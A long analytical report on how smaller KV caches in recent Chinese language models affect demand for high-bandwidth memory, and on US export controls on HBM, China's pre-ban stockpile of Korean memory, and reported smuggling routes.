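By mid-2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba had all published designs for contexts of about a million tokens. DeepSeek has cut the cache furthest. Its *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges the entries of neighbouring tokens before storing them. Some layers merge a few tokens into each entry and read only the most relevant entries, while others merge many more tokens into each entry and read every entry. At a million tokens, the larger V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, and the smaller V4-Flash needs 7%.

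*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives a figure of 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's and 1/437 of that of DeepSeek's first model. The published design accounts for this number exactly:

1. Of the model's 40 layers, only four create a long-range cache. Most of the others reuse one that an earlier layer made.
2. Three of these four layers merge every two tokens into one entry, and the fourth keeps one entry per token. Together they store 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token.
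3. Each entry has 512 four-bit numbers and 32 one-byte scale factors, which makes 288 bytes. Its index key has 128 four-bit numbers and 4 bytes of scale factors, another 68.
4. The total is 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes.

Each layer also keeps a window of the last 128 tokens, but this adds only a few megabytes per user. DeepSeek found that the four-bit format only slightly reduced performance. The calculations for each new token rise by just a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

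Kimi K3 combines both approaches to shrinking the cache, with 69 layers that use linear attention and 24 that use latent attention, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a post by developers of serving software, puts the part of the cache that grows with context length at about 27 kilobytes per token, or 27 GB at a million tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives a similar outside estimate of 24 GiB (26 GB). A model of the same size with no sharing or compression would need 2.5 TiB by the same estimate, or 107 times as much. Most of that reduction comes from latent attention, since using it in all 93 layers would make the cache only about four times as large as K3's.

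The linear layers also use memory. Their fixed-size table takes 54 MB on each chip in a group of eight, or about 430 MB in total. LMSYS reports that a running request reserves at least four such tables, partly so that other requests can reuse its earlier text. Even a one-line question therefore reserves at least 1.7 GB, as much as 64,000 tokens of ordinary K3 cache.

The way operators divide a model among chips can also waste capacity. Under the usual method, called tensor parallelism, each of the eight chips keeps a full copy of K3's latent cache, so a million-token conversation takes up 27 GB on every chip. LMSYS instead splits the cache so that each chip stores every eighth token, which makes room for about 7.9 times as much context on the same hardware.

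*Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) lists the dimensions of several of Alibaba's small Qwen3.5 models. The 9-billion-parameter version caches 16,384 numbers per token, or 33 kilobytes at 16 bits each. At a million tokens, it would need more cache than Kimi K3, a model about 300 times its size, mainly because its ordinary attention layers do not use latent attention.

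The newer Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps the three-to-one mixture and makes the ordinary layers sparse. Each of these layers reads about 2,048 selected tokens, and the Qwen team found that their attention ran 4.9 times faster during decode at a million tokens. The speedup is far smaller than the cut in tokens read, partly because the chip still has to score a compressed index of the whole context.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache at 1 million tokens |
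|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter example | 328 kB | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 kB | 70 GB |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33 kB | 33 GB |
| Kimi K3 | about 27 kB | about 27 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5 kB | about 5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 kB | about 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.89 GB |

The V4 figures follow from ratios DeepSeek gives, and the million-token figures for V3 and the example model are hypothetical. The fixed tables in Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 take up additional memory. The 74 GB that held the caches of six users of the example model at 32,768 tokens each could hold those of about 80 V4.1-Flash users at a million tokens each.

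### Whether smaller caches reduce the need for HBM

One view is that such savings relax the HBM shortage, because each stack now serves many more people. The opposing view is that operators use the savings for longer contexts, larger models and more users. DeepSeek's reports support both views. DeepSeek says the changes in V4.1-Flash "greatly ease pressure on HBM and SSD capacity" and prepare the way for larger deployments. It says in the V4 report that its savings allow it to offer million-token contexts routinely.

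The history of context lengths supports the second view. *FengHuang* (2025) notes that the maximum rose from 8,000 tokens in Grok-1 to 128,000 in Qwen3 and 160,000 in DeepSeek's models. These are 16-fold and 20-fold increases, while latent attention shrinks the cache by a factor of at most 10. The paper also predicts that agents will push lengths up further. Growing demand would help justify the new memory system it proposes, but the million-token models of 2026 support the prediction. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) gives another example, the Chinese company MiniMax, which used linear attention to offer a context of four million tokens.

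Longer contexts have in effect used up Moonshot's memory savings, but DeepSeek has kept most of its own. One user of DeepSeek's V3 needs about 11 GB of cache at 160,000 tokens. At a full million tokens, a user of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash needs less than a tenth as much as the V3 user, while a user of Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs more than twice as much.

Very long contexts may also be less useful than their advertised size suggests. The Qwen team tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on retrieval, with eight similar passages hidden in a long text. With sparse attention, the model scored 93% at 256,000 tokens, 41% at 512,000 and 26% at a million. Full attention did worse at the two longest lengths. Users have little reason to fill a context that the model cannot search reliably, so context lengths may grow more slowly until accuracy improves.

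Larger models use up some of the memory that a smaller cache saves. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network, up from 284 billion in V4-Flash. At half a byte each, the extra weights take up 134 GB, about as much as the smaller cache saves for 50 users with a million tokens each. A large service has many more users than that, so it still saves memory overall.

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights need at least 1.4 TB in their four-bit format, which alone would fill the memory of almost ten 950DTs. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators. Sixty-four 950DTs would have room for about 280 conversations of a million tokens each, if the group stored each cache only once.

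The number of users is the hardest factor to predict. Cheaper long contexts encourage people to run agents that send the same long history at every turn. Moonshot charges a tenth as much for cached input as for new input, and reports that over 90% of input in coding work is cached. Operators can move idle caches to cheaper memory, but the cache for an active request must be in memory that the processor can read quickly.

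Zhao and colleagues cite estimates that models' memory needs grow more than tenfold a year, while the capacity of fast memory such as HBM grows by less than 50%. A trend that steep could not last long, and the newest DeepSeek caches depart sharply from it. Still, memory prices surged in 2026 while these designs were spreading, which suggests the memory savings had not yet caught up with worldwide demand.

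For Chinese inference, total demand matters less than this dispute implies. If operators have more requests than they can serve, a smaller cache lets them serve more with each stack of HBM, but another stack would still raise output, so HBM can remain the limit. It stops being the limit if operators run out of requests, or if caches become so small that something else runs short. On the 950DT, that could well be arithmetic capacity, as the example with latent attention shows.

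The savings are also available to anyone with Nvidia chips. Moonshot has published K3's weights, LMSYS tested the model on Nvidia's GB300, and vLLM (2026), another serving project, prepared versions for Nvidia and AMD. DeepSeek chose a cache format that works on many kinds of hardware because the chip converts its four-bit numbers back before calculating with them.

With grouped-query attention, Nvidia's B300 has room for 20 users of the example model at 32,768 tokens, and the 950DT has room for six. With latent attention, the B300 has room for 94 and the 950DT for 32, so the B300's lead stays at about three to one. If caches shrink until compute is the limit, that lead could grow, because the B300 is further ahead of the 950DT in compute than in memory. Smaller caches let China generate more text with the HBM it has, but they do not close the gap with countries that can buy Nvidia's best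 chips.

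## What the US export controls on high-bandwidth memory cover

Until the end of 2024, the US restricted the sale of finished AI chips to China but not the HBM that goes into them, so a Chinese company could design its own processor and buy the HBM from South Korea. On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued a rule to stop this, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In the rule, the bureau explains that Chinese AI chips rely on imported HBM and that controlling it should slow China's efforts to make such chips. The third premise, that China cannot get enough foreign HBM, depends first on how much this rule covers.

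### The entry for HBM

US export controls work from a numbered list of goods. Entry 3A090 already covered advanced AI chips, and the new rule added a paragraph, 3A090.c, for HBM. It covers memory with a *memory bandwidth density* above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, where:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack.

If the stack comes inside a package, the calculation uses the package's bandwidth and area instead. The controls also cover memory that exceeds the threshold but follows no published HBM standard.

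The bureau chose bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. Under a limit of 300 GB/s per stack, a manufacturer could replace one 110-square-millimetre stack delivering 460 GB/s with two stacks of half the size, each delivering 230 GB/s, and sell both freely. The density would be 4.2 GB/s per square millimetre either way. Using density also excludes ordinary memory. An LPDDR5 module with 51 GB/s would have to be smaller than 26 square millimetres, about 5 millimetres on each side, to exceed the threshold.

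Exporters need a licence to send this memory to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. Officials review applications with a *presumption of denial*, meaning they refuse them by default. They approve them by default if the recipient is a company with no headquarters or ultimate parent in those places, such as an American firm's packaging plant in China. Shipments to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary also need a licence, but most other shipments between third countries do not.

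US law covers Samsung's and SK Hynix's Korean-made memory through a *foreign direct product rule*. Such a rule puts a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is itself such a product. Chip plants everywhere use American tools, and the equipment part of the bureau's rule presumes that at least one such tool helped to make any given chip. HBM from a Korean factory therefore needs a US licence before it can go to Huawei, even if it never passes through the United States.

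### Whether HBM2E is controlled

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has described the ban as covering memory more advanced than HBM2E. If that were right, China could still buy suitable memory for the Ascend 910C, whose stacks need to deliver only 400 GB/s each. The description is easy to check against the threshold, given a stack's bandwidth and area.

ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a conference talk, gives both. SK Hynix's stacks measured 10 by 11 millimetres, or 110 square millimetres, before HBM4, and its HBM2E delivered 460 GB/s:

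460 GB/s ÷ 110 mm² ≈ 4.2 GB/s per mm².

That is more than twice the threshold. Slower HBM2E is also well above it. Micron describes a version with 1,024 connections running at 3.2 gigabits per second each, which comes to 410 GB/s and a density of 3.7 GB/s per square millimeter on the same area.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack | Area | Density, GB/s per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256–307 GB/s | 110 mm² (assumed) | 2.3–2.8 |
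| HBM2E | 410–460 GB/s | 110 mm² | 3.7–4.2 |
| HBM3 | 717–819 GB/s | 110 mm² | 6.5–7.4 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 GB/s | 110 mm² | 9.3 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 GB/s | 136 mm² | 15 |

The lower HBM3 figure and the HBM3E and HBM4 figures come from SK Hynix. The higher HBM3 figure is the JEDEC standard's maximum, as reported in Mujtaba's *JEDEC Publishes HBM3 High Bandwidth Memory Standard*. The HBM2 range comes from a reference page, *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) HBM1/HBM2/HBM2E/HBM3/HBM4*.

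HBM2E is therefore controlled, and the SemiAnalysis description is wrong about the text of the rule. HBM2 is slightly less certain because its row assumes the footprint of later generations. A 256 GB/s stack would have to cover at least 128 square millimetres to escape the control, 16% more than HBM2E does, and a 307 GB/s stack would have to cover 154. Footprints that large seem unlikely for an older and simpler product. The bureau said that "All HBM stacks currently in production exceed this threshold."

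### The exception for memory below 3.3

The confusion may come from a licence exception in the rule that separates HBM2 from HBM2E. The exception lets some exporters ship HBM without applying for a licence if its bandwidth density is below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. For a stack with an assumed area of 110 square millimetres, the bandwidth must be below 363 GB/s. HBM2 meets this limit, but the HBM2E versions in the table do not.

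The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets out who may use it and how:

1. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of partner countries, which includes South Korea, and must not have a Chinese parent.
2. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory itself. Sales to distributors do not qualify.
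3. The memory must go straight to the plant that will package it with the processor. The plant cannot be one in China where advanced chips are also made.
4. If an American or allied company owns the packaging plant, the plant must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other plant must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the stacks in them.
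5. If more than 1% of the stacks are missing from that count, shipments to that designer or plant must stop until the exporter has resolved the discrepancy. If it cannot do so, it has 60 days to report the matter.

The finished chips must also fall below the performance limits for AI chips, unless the work is done for foreign companies under a separate temporary licence. The bureau presents the exception as a way for American and allied firms to keep using packaging plants in China. The exception is somewhat broader as written, since it allows Chinese-owned plants that meet the return-and-count condition and does not exclude every Chinese designer. It still does not permit the supply of memory for Ascend accelerators, which need faster memory than it allows and exceed the performance limits.

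The temporary licence lets companies from outside China send HBM there for manufacturing if the final product is for use elsewhere or if the memory goes into a harmless product such as consumer electronics. As written in December 2024, it expires on December 31, 2026.

### The four weeks before compliance

The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM controls until December 31. Grunewald and Akula count this delay among the rule's worst flaws, because Chinese companies used it to buy Samsung's memory in bulk.

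The bureau said it staggered the dates to give companies notice and time to classify their products. That reason is reasonable for the equipment controls, where classification can depend on gas pressures, film thicknesses and etching rates, but much weaker for HBM. An exporter only had to divide one number by another, and the bureau had already announced that every HBM stack on the market exceeded the threshold.

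Grunewald and Akula want future controls to come with as little warning as possible, even if that means less support from allies. But an immediate start date would have removed only part of the warning. By their account, the US government had signalled for nine months that HBM controls were coming, and Chinese firms were already stockpiling during that time. To prevent that early stockpiling too, Washington would have had to keep the plan quiet while negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands over the equipment half of the same rule.

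### Memory packaged with a processor

The HBM entry covers memory sold on its own. It no longer applies once a manufacturer has packaged a stack with a logic die whose main job is processing. The other paragraphs of 3A090 then determine whether the chip needs a licence, based on *total processing performance*, which combines the chip's speed with the number of bits in its calculations, and *performance density*, which also takes the die's area into account. Neither measure depends on the memory. A weak processor with several stacks of HBM attached can therefore go to China even though the same stacks could not go by themselves.

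The bureau chose not to apply a separate test to HBM built into a larger product. Export law generally classifies a machine as a whole rather than by its parts, and a separate test would have covered consumer products that contain HBM. Officials judged that the existing controls on processors were sufficient for anything with HBM inside it. To stop sellers from arguing that the logic circuits in a stack's base die make it a processor, the rule specifies that memory permanently attached to only a control interface still counts as memory.

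The controls left a gap for buyers who want a package only for its memory. Grunewald and Akula describe reports that Taiwanese firms attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple chips so that customers in China could remove it. The processor limits work tolerably well for finished AI chips, because buyers normally pay for the processor, but they fail when the processor is included only as a way to ship the memory.

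Existing warnings to manufacturers did not fit this case either. Since 2023, a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors has counted as a *red flag*, meaning the seller must investigate before shipping. The very simple processors in these packages would presumably have far fewer transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the checks in January 2025 after finding that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). But it was looking for powerful processors that customers had passed off as weak ones, and the processors in these packages really were weak.

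Grunewald and Akula propose a new red flag for orders in which the memory would be easy to remove, along with investigations of the firms involved. This would be simpler than rewriting the entry, but it would leave the legal test unchanged, so a seller who did not know the buyer's intention might still be acting legally.

### Equipment and the definition of advanced DRAM

Blocking imports of HBM gives China a stronger reason to make its own, but the rule also restricts the tools for doing so. It controls machines for two etching steps used to form a stack's through-silicon vias. In the first, the manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes into each wafer, which it then fills with copper. In the second, after grinding the wafer thin from the back, it etches away more silicon to expose the copper.

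For the first step, the controls cover tools that make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. Such a tool could make a hole 5 micrometres wide and 50 micrometres deep in about seven minutes. The bureau chose these thresholds to cover the tools needed for high-volume production of stacked chips and exclude those for older processes. Other entries cover machines that deposit metals and insulators in advanced DRAM.

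Grunewald and Akula object that the rule omits tools for hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly, copper to copper, instead of with the small solder bumps used now. The omission matters more for future generations of HBM than for current ones. ServeTheHome reports that SK Hynix has built its 16-die HBM3E without hybrid bonding and presents the technique as the way to build stacks of 20 or more. China's manufacturers are still working on much shorter stacks. If the US wants to control these tools, it would be better to do so before Chinese firms need them and start buying.

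A second set of controls depends on what a factory makes. US rules restrict supplies to Chinese plants that produce "advanced-node" chips, including design software for such chips. For DRAM, the test used to be a *half-pitch* of 18 nanometres or less, half-pitch being half the distance between repeating lines on the die. The December 2024 rule replaced it with two alternatives:

- a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or
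- a memory density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

The first test, based on cell area, is nearly equivalent to the old 18-nanometre half-pitch test. A conventional DRAM cell covers about six times the square of the half-pitch, so an 18-nanometre half-pitch gives a cell area of 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres. But manufacturers can fit more memory into the same area by laying out the cells more compactly, which the old test did not measure.

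The second alternative covers HBM. An 8 GB stack of HBM2 holds 64 gigabits and occupies 110 square millimetres, so its density is 0.58 gigabits per square millimetre, twice the limit. Each of its eight dies alone would have a density of only 0.07. A company can therefore no longer avoid the controls by stacking dies from an older process. (An explanatory note in the rule gives density in gigabytes, apparently by mistake, which would put the 8 GB stack below the limit.) The bureau said it meant only to prevent workarounds, "especially the production of high bandwidth memory for advanced computing ICs", and not to change the current effect of the controls. Its January 2025 rule further amended and clarified the December one.

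These restrictions apply to individual plants, and a company can make advanced chips in one building but not in the one beside it. The bureau treats physically connected buildings as a warning sign. If one makes advanced chips, an exporter must assume they all do unless it can show otherwise.

### The exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands

Some of the most important chip-making machines come from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The rule extends US jurisdiction to the most sensitive foreign tools going to any buyer in China, and to a longer list of foreign tools going to specified companies. Both provisions reach unusually far because a machine can come under US jurisdiction merely by containing a chip made with American tools, and nearly every modern machine contains one.

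The bureau then largely waived this power for exporters in a list of allied countries. It says their governments belong to the international export-control agreements and can control the important tools themselves. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a think-tank analysis, describes the exemptions as a reward for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that align their own controls with American policy. Korean HBM got no comparable exemption, so the United States controls it under its own law instead of relying on the Korean government.

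Grunewald and Akula argue that allied controls are not an adequate replacement. Dutch and Japanese firms may still sell China older immersion lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. Chinese factories can use these machines to make finer features than they were built for by printing each layer in several passes, although this is slower and produces more defective dies. Japanese law also lacks the broad American power to restrict sales to a named company. Grunewald and Akula would have the US press the Dutch to stop servicing ASML's machines in China and, as a last resort, withdraw Japan's exemption. Their caution about the exemption is justified because the controls depend partly on Japanese and Dutch cooperation.

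### Why CXMT stayed off the Entity List

Alongside the rule, the bureau added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to which American firms can sell only with a hard-to-get licence. The bureau did not add CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker and its main hope for domestic HBM. Grunewald and Akula attribute this to extensive Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China.

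CXMT is still subject to the country-wide controls on sensitive tools and the restrictions on any plant that makes advanced DRAM. If it were listed, American suppliers would need a licence for all its factories and for much less sensitive goods, and they would no longer have to work out what each building produced. A listing would restrict Japanese suppliers less. A May 2025 letter published by Senator Schumer's office (2025) urged the bureau to list CXMT and apply the foreign direct product rule to it. Even then, the allied exemptions could let CXMT buy much Japanese equipment, which is why Grunewald and Akula want a listing together with changes in Japan. CXMT has also stockpiled tools, so any listing would take time to have an effect.

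The bureau was reportedly considering a listing that same month. A government committee approved it in 2025, along with listings for DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. Officials then held back publication to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, and an approved listing has no legal force until the government publishes it. By June 2026, the government had not updated the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026).

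CXMT is on a different list, the Pentagon's register of Chinese military companies. TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) reports that the June 8, 2026 edition names CXMT, with a ban on defence procurement from June 30. The listing affects CXMT's customers rather than its suppliers, so it does not keep tools for making HBM out of its factories. CXMT evidently still considers the listing harmful. It is suing the Pentagon to overturn it while trying to sell more memory abroad, as Wang reports in *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* (2026).

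### The law since the 2025 trade talks

China asked for relief from the HBM controls during its 2025 trade talks with the United States, but got concessions on other things instead. The main one concerned the *Affiliates Rule* of September 2025, which would have extended Entity List restrictions to any company owned 50% or more by listed parties. Their stakes are added together, so the rule would cover a company owned 35% by one listed company and 15% by another, an example given by Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year. China in turn suspended its October restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025).

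The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. The day the US extension took effect, China announced that it would suspend its export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026).

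The Affiliates Rule changes little for HBM itself. A Huawei subsidiary in China needs a licence for HBM whether or not it is listed, because the control applies to the whole country. The rule's suspension matters more for equipment and materials that only listed companies have trouble buying. Grunewald and Akula expect these companies to keep obtaining them through subsidiaries. This can be lawful, but Kharon notes that a subsidiary acting as a front for its listed parent would probably still break US rules.

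Finished chips have become easier to sell to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review, in line with the decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200. The presumption of denial still applies to HBM sold on its own, so the US may approve a sale of HBM inside an American accelerator and refuse the same memory to Huawei. Grunewald and Akula think these policies fit together, because Chinese companies that can buy good American chips have less reason to buy Huawei's, and the HBM controls keep Huawei's supply small. The controls are therefore a better guide to how many accelerators China can build than to how much HBM its data centres can use.

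The latest major rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence for AI chips destined for data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement specifically excludes 3A090.c, the HBM entry. The rule also keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule on which the HBM control depends. The HBM entry was therefore still in force almost two years after its introduction, despite China's request.

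Proposals in Congress mostly concern equipment and enforcement. The bipartisan MATCH Act would restrict the tools that Chinese memory makers need, through agreements with allies or, failing that, through American controls on foreign firms. Sobolik, who argues for it at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, wants to deny CXMT the means to compete worldwide. The bill would address the weakness that Grunewald and Akula find in the allied exemptions, but it risks a dispute with the governments that benefit from them. Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay rewards to people who report smuggling. Seyfferth's *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT* (2026) describes Senator Cotton's demand in November 2026 to shut CXMT out of the American market. That could reduce the company's sales, but, like the Pentagon's list, it would not stop equipment from reaching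 its factories.

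## The Samsung and SK Hynix stockpile and later foreign supply

SemiAnalysis estimates that China bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the export ban took effect, and Huawei relied largely on them for its 2025 accelerators. The third premise, that China cannot get enough foreign HBM, therefore depends on how much of this stockpile is left and how much memory has arrived since, either smuggled or inside Nvidia's accelerators.

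### Purchases before the deadline

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025) put the stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) attributed 11.4 million of those stacks to Samsung, which sent 7 million of them to China in the month between the rule's announcement and the compliance date. This implies that Samsung had already shipped the other 4.4 million before the announcement. The remaining 1.6 million stacks came from other suppliers and other methods of shipment.

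Samsung could hardly have made 7 million stacks from scratch in a month. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator, so Samsung must have begun most of those stacks before the US published the rule. In ChinaTalk's interview *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Patel blamed Washington's nine months of warning. Samsung also had memory to spare. According to Patel and colleagues, it had failed to get its memory into Western accelerators and instead sold it to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei.

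Grunewald and Akula reach the same total of 13 million stacks but divide it differently. In their account, Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the announcement, followed by the 7 million in the final month, with none from other suppliers. Their 6 million equals the 4.4 million early Samsung stacks plus the 1.6 million from elsewhere, so they may have subtracted 7 million from the total and attributed the rest to Samsung. They value the final month's purchases at more than $1 billion, or at least $143 a stack.

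SemiAnalysis published the figure first, and later writers appear to have taken it from there, so these accounts are not independent. SemiAnalysis credits its charts to its own research and company reports, which gives outsiders little to check the count against. The firm also argues openly for tighter controls, so it has some interest in reporting a large number.

Huawei's output provides a rough check on the stockpile estimate. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with eight stacks each. If the rest were 910Bs with four, the finished accelerators alone would have held about 5.8 million stacks. Chinese manufacturers had made very little HBM by then, so nearly all of this memory must have been foreign. That supports a stockpile of many millions, but the check is too rough to show whether it was 13 million or, say, 9 million. It is also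 not independent, because the output figures and the stockpile estimate both come from SemiAnalysis.

### The teardown of the Ascend 910C

Teardowns of the 910C provide physical evidence of the kind of memory in the stockpile. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to identify their makers, examined several samples in 2025. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the logic dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. The memory was HBM2E, made by Samsung in one sample and by SK Hynix in another.

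Both Korean companies denied dealing with Huawei. SK Hynix said it had "ceased all transactions with Huawei after the restrictions were placed in 2020". Samsung said it strictly followed US export rules and had no business relationships with the entities listed in them. Bloomberg could not establish when or how Huawei obtained the memory.

The denials do not contradict the stockpile estimate. Until the end of 2024, a Korean company could legally sell HBM to most Chinese customers, and according to SemiAnalysis, such customers supplied Huawei. Huawei had obtained its TSMC dies in a similar way, through an intermediary, Sophgo, that did not tell TSMC who the real buyer was.

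Finding SK Hynix memory is evidence against a stockpile made up only of Samsung memory, so it favours SemiAnalysis's split over Grunewald and Akula's, although Grunewald and Akula say elsewhere that Huawei uses some SK Hynix memory. A teardown of a few samples can identify the memory's maker and generation, but not how many stacks Huawei bought or how many were left.

### What remained for 2026

Epoch AI estimates the remainder by subtracting what Huawei has used from what it bought. It assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, which matches the 910C's 128 GB across eight stacks. It also assumes that 80% of the stockpile went to Huawei and that packaging yield is 80%, so one in five accelerators fails when the manufacturer joins the memory to the logic dies, and its memory is lost.

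1. Huawei's share is 80% of 13 million, or 10.4 million stacks.
2. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each. At 80% yield, they used 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 million stacks.
3. It also made 610,000 910Cs with eight stacks each, which used 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 = 6.1 million.
4. That leaves 10.4 − 7.6 = 2.8 million stacks.
5. These can make 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 more 910Cs.

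The result is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so modest changes in the assumptions affect it a lot. The next table shows the result for other shares and yields.

| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 70% yield | 80% yield | 90% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| 70% | 40,000 | 150,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 150,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| 90% | 260,000 | 410,000 | 560,000 |
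| 100% | 380,000 | 540,000 | 700,000 |

Most of this range is hard to rule out. SemiAnalysis's April article attributed the whole stockpile to Huawei, which would leave enough memory for 540,000 910Cs at Epoch AI's yield. Grunewald and Akula use a 70% yield to estimate how many accelerators China's own HBM could supply, and at that yield Epoch AI's figure of 280,000 falls to 150,000. Only a 60% share combined with a 70% yield is impossible, because Huawei would have run out of memory before finishing the accelerators that Epoch AI counts.

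The remainder depends just as much on the size of the stockpile. If China bought 10% fewer stacks, 11.7 million instead of 13 million, the remainder falls by 37%, to about 176,000 accelerators. At 10 million stacks, it falls to 40,000.

Past production is also uncertain, and each 910C Huawei has already made means one fewer can come from the remaining stock. If Huawei has made 653,000 910Cs, SemiAnalysis's figure, instead of 610,000, it would have enough memory left for 237,000 more. A much lower figure of 200,000 Ascends for 2025 has also circulated. If it were right, Huawei would have enough memory for several hundred thousand additional accelerators, but Patel and colleagues consider it far too low.

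Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will use the last of it in 2026. One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch AI counts only late-2024 production against the stockpile. Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends over the whole of 2024, by SemiAnalysis's estimate. If all of them were 910Bs and used memory from the 13 million stacks, the memory left for 2026 would have been enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. Samsung shipped more than half of the stockpile in December 2024, too late for most of that year's accelerators, but the earlier purchases could have supplied them.

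Epoch AI then raises its figure from 280,000 to 430,000. It estimates that smuggled HBM supplied about 150,000 of the 910Cs Huawei made in 2025, which would have saved the same amount of stockpiled HBM for 2026. More than a third of the higher figure therefore depends on an estimate of smuggling, which is much less certain than the rest.

### Why the leftover memory does not suit the 950DT

Huawei can use the remaining HBM2E stacks only in an older accelerator. They are less than half as fast as the stacks a 950DT needs. Epoch AI points out that they are also too small, at 16 GB each, since even the 96 GB version of the 950DT needs 24 GB per stack.

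Even if Huawei redesigned the package to accept HBM2E, four stacks would give it 64 GB and about 1.8 TB/s, which is half the 950PR's capacity and only slightly more bandwidth.

The 910C can use these stacks, and its memory bandwidth is 80% of the 950DT's, so 280,000 more 910Cs would add a useful amount of decode capacity. But Huawei has to keep producing an older processor to use the memory, and the stockpile doesn't increase the supply of its newer accelerators.

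### Reports of smuggling since the ban

HBM kept reaching China after December 2024, largely because the ban does not apply to memory packaged with a processor. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues alleged that two Taiwanese companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, were supplying it this way. CoAsia distributes Samsung's HBM in Greater China, and Faraday designs chips for other companies. The memory was HBM2E, and Patel and colleagues thought the shipments were technically legal. Their main evidence was a sharp rise in CoAsia's revenue just after the controls began.

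By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that their exposure of the scheme had stopped this flow, since the company's revenue had returned to normal. They warned that other sources might remain. The timing of the earlier jump in revenue is suggestive, but it does not show what the company sold or where the goods ended up.

The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, published in November 2026, describes a trade in Samsung and SK Hynix memory that uses the same gap in the rule. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on memory from the two Korean companies, and has asked some of those customers to find the memory themselves. The Korean newspaper article *"삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* (한, 2026) adds that Huawei's customers are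 reportedly the main buyers of smuggled HBM.

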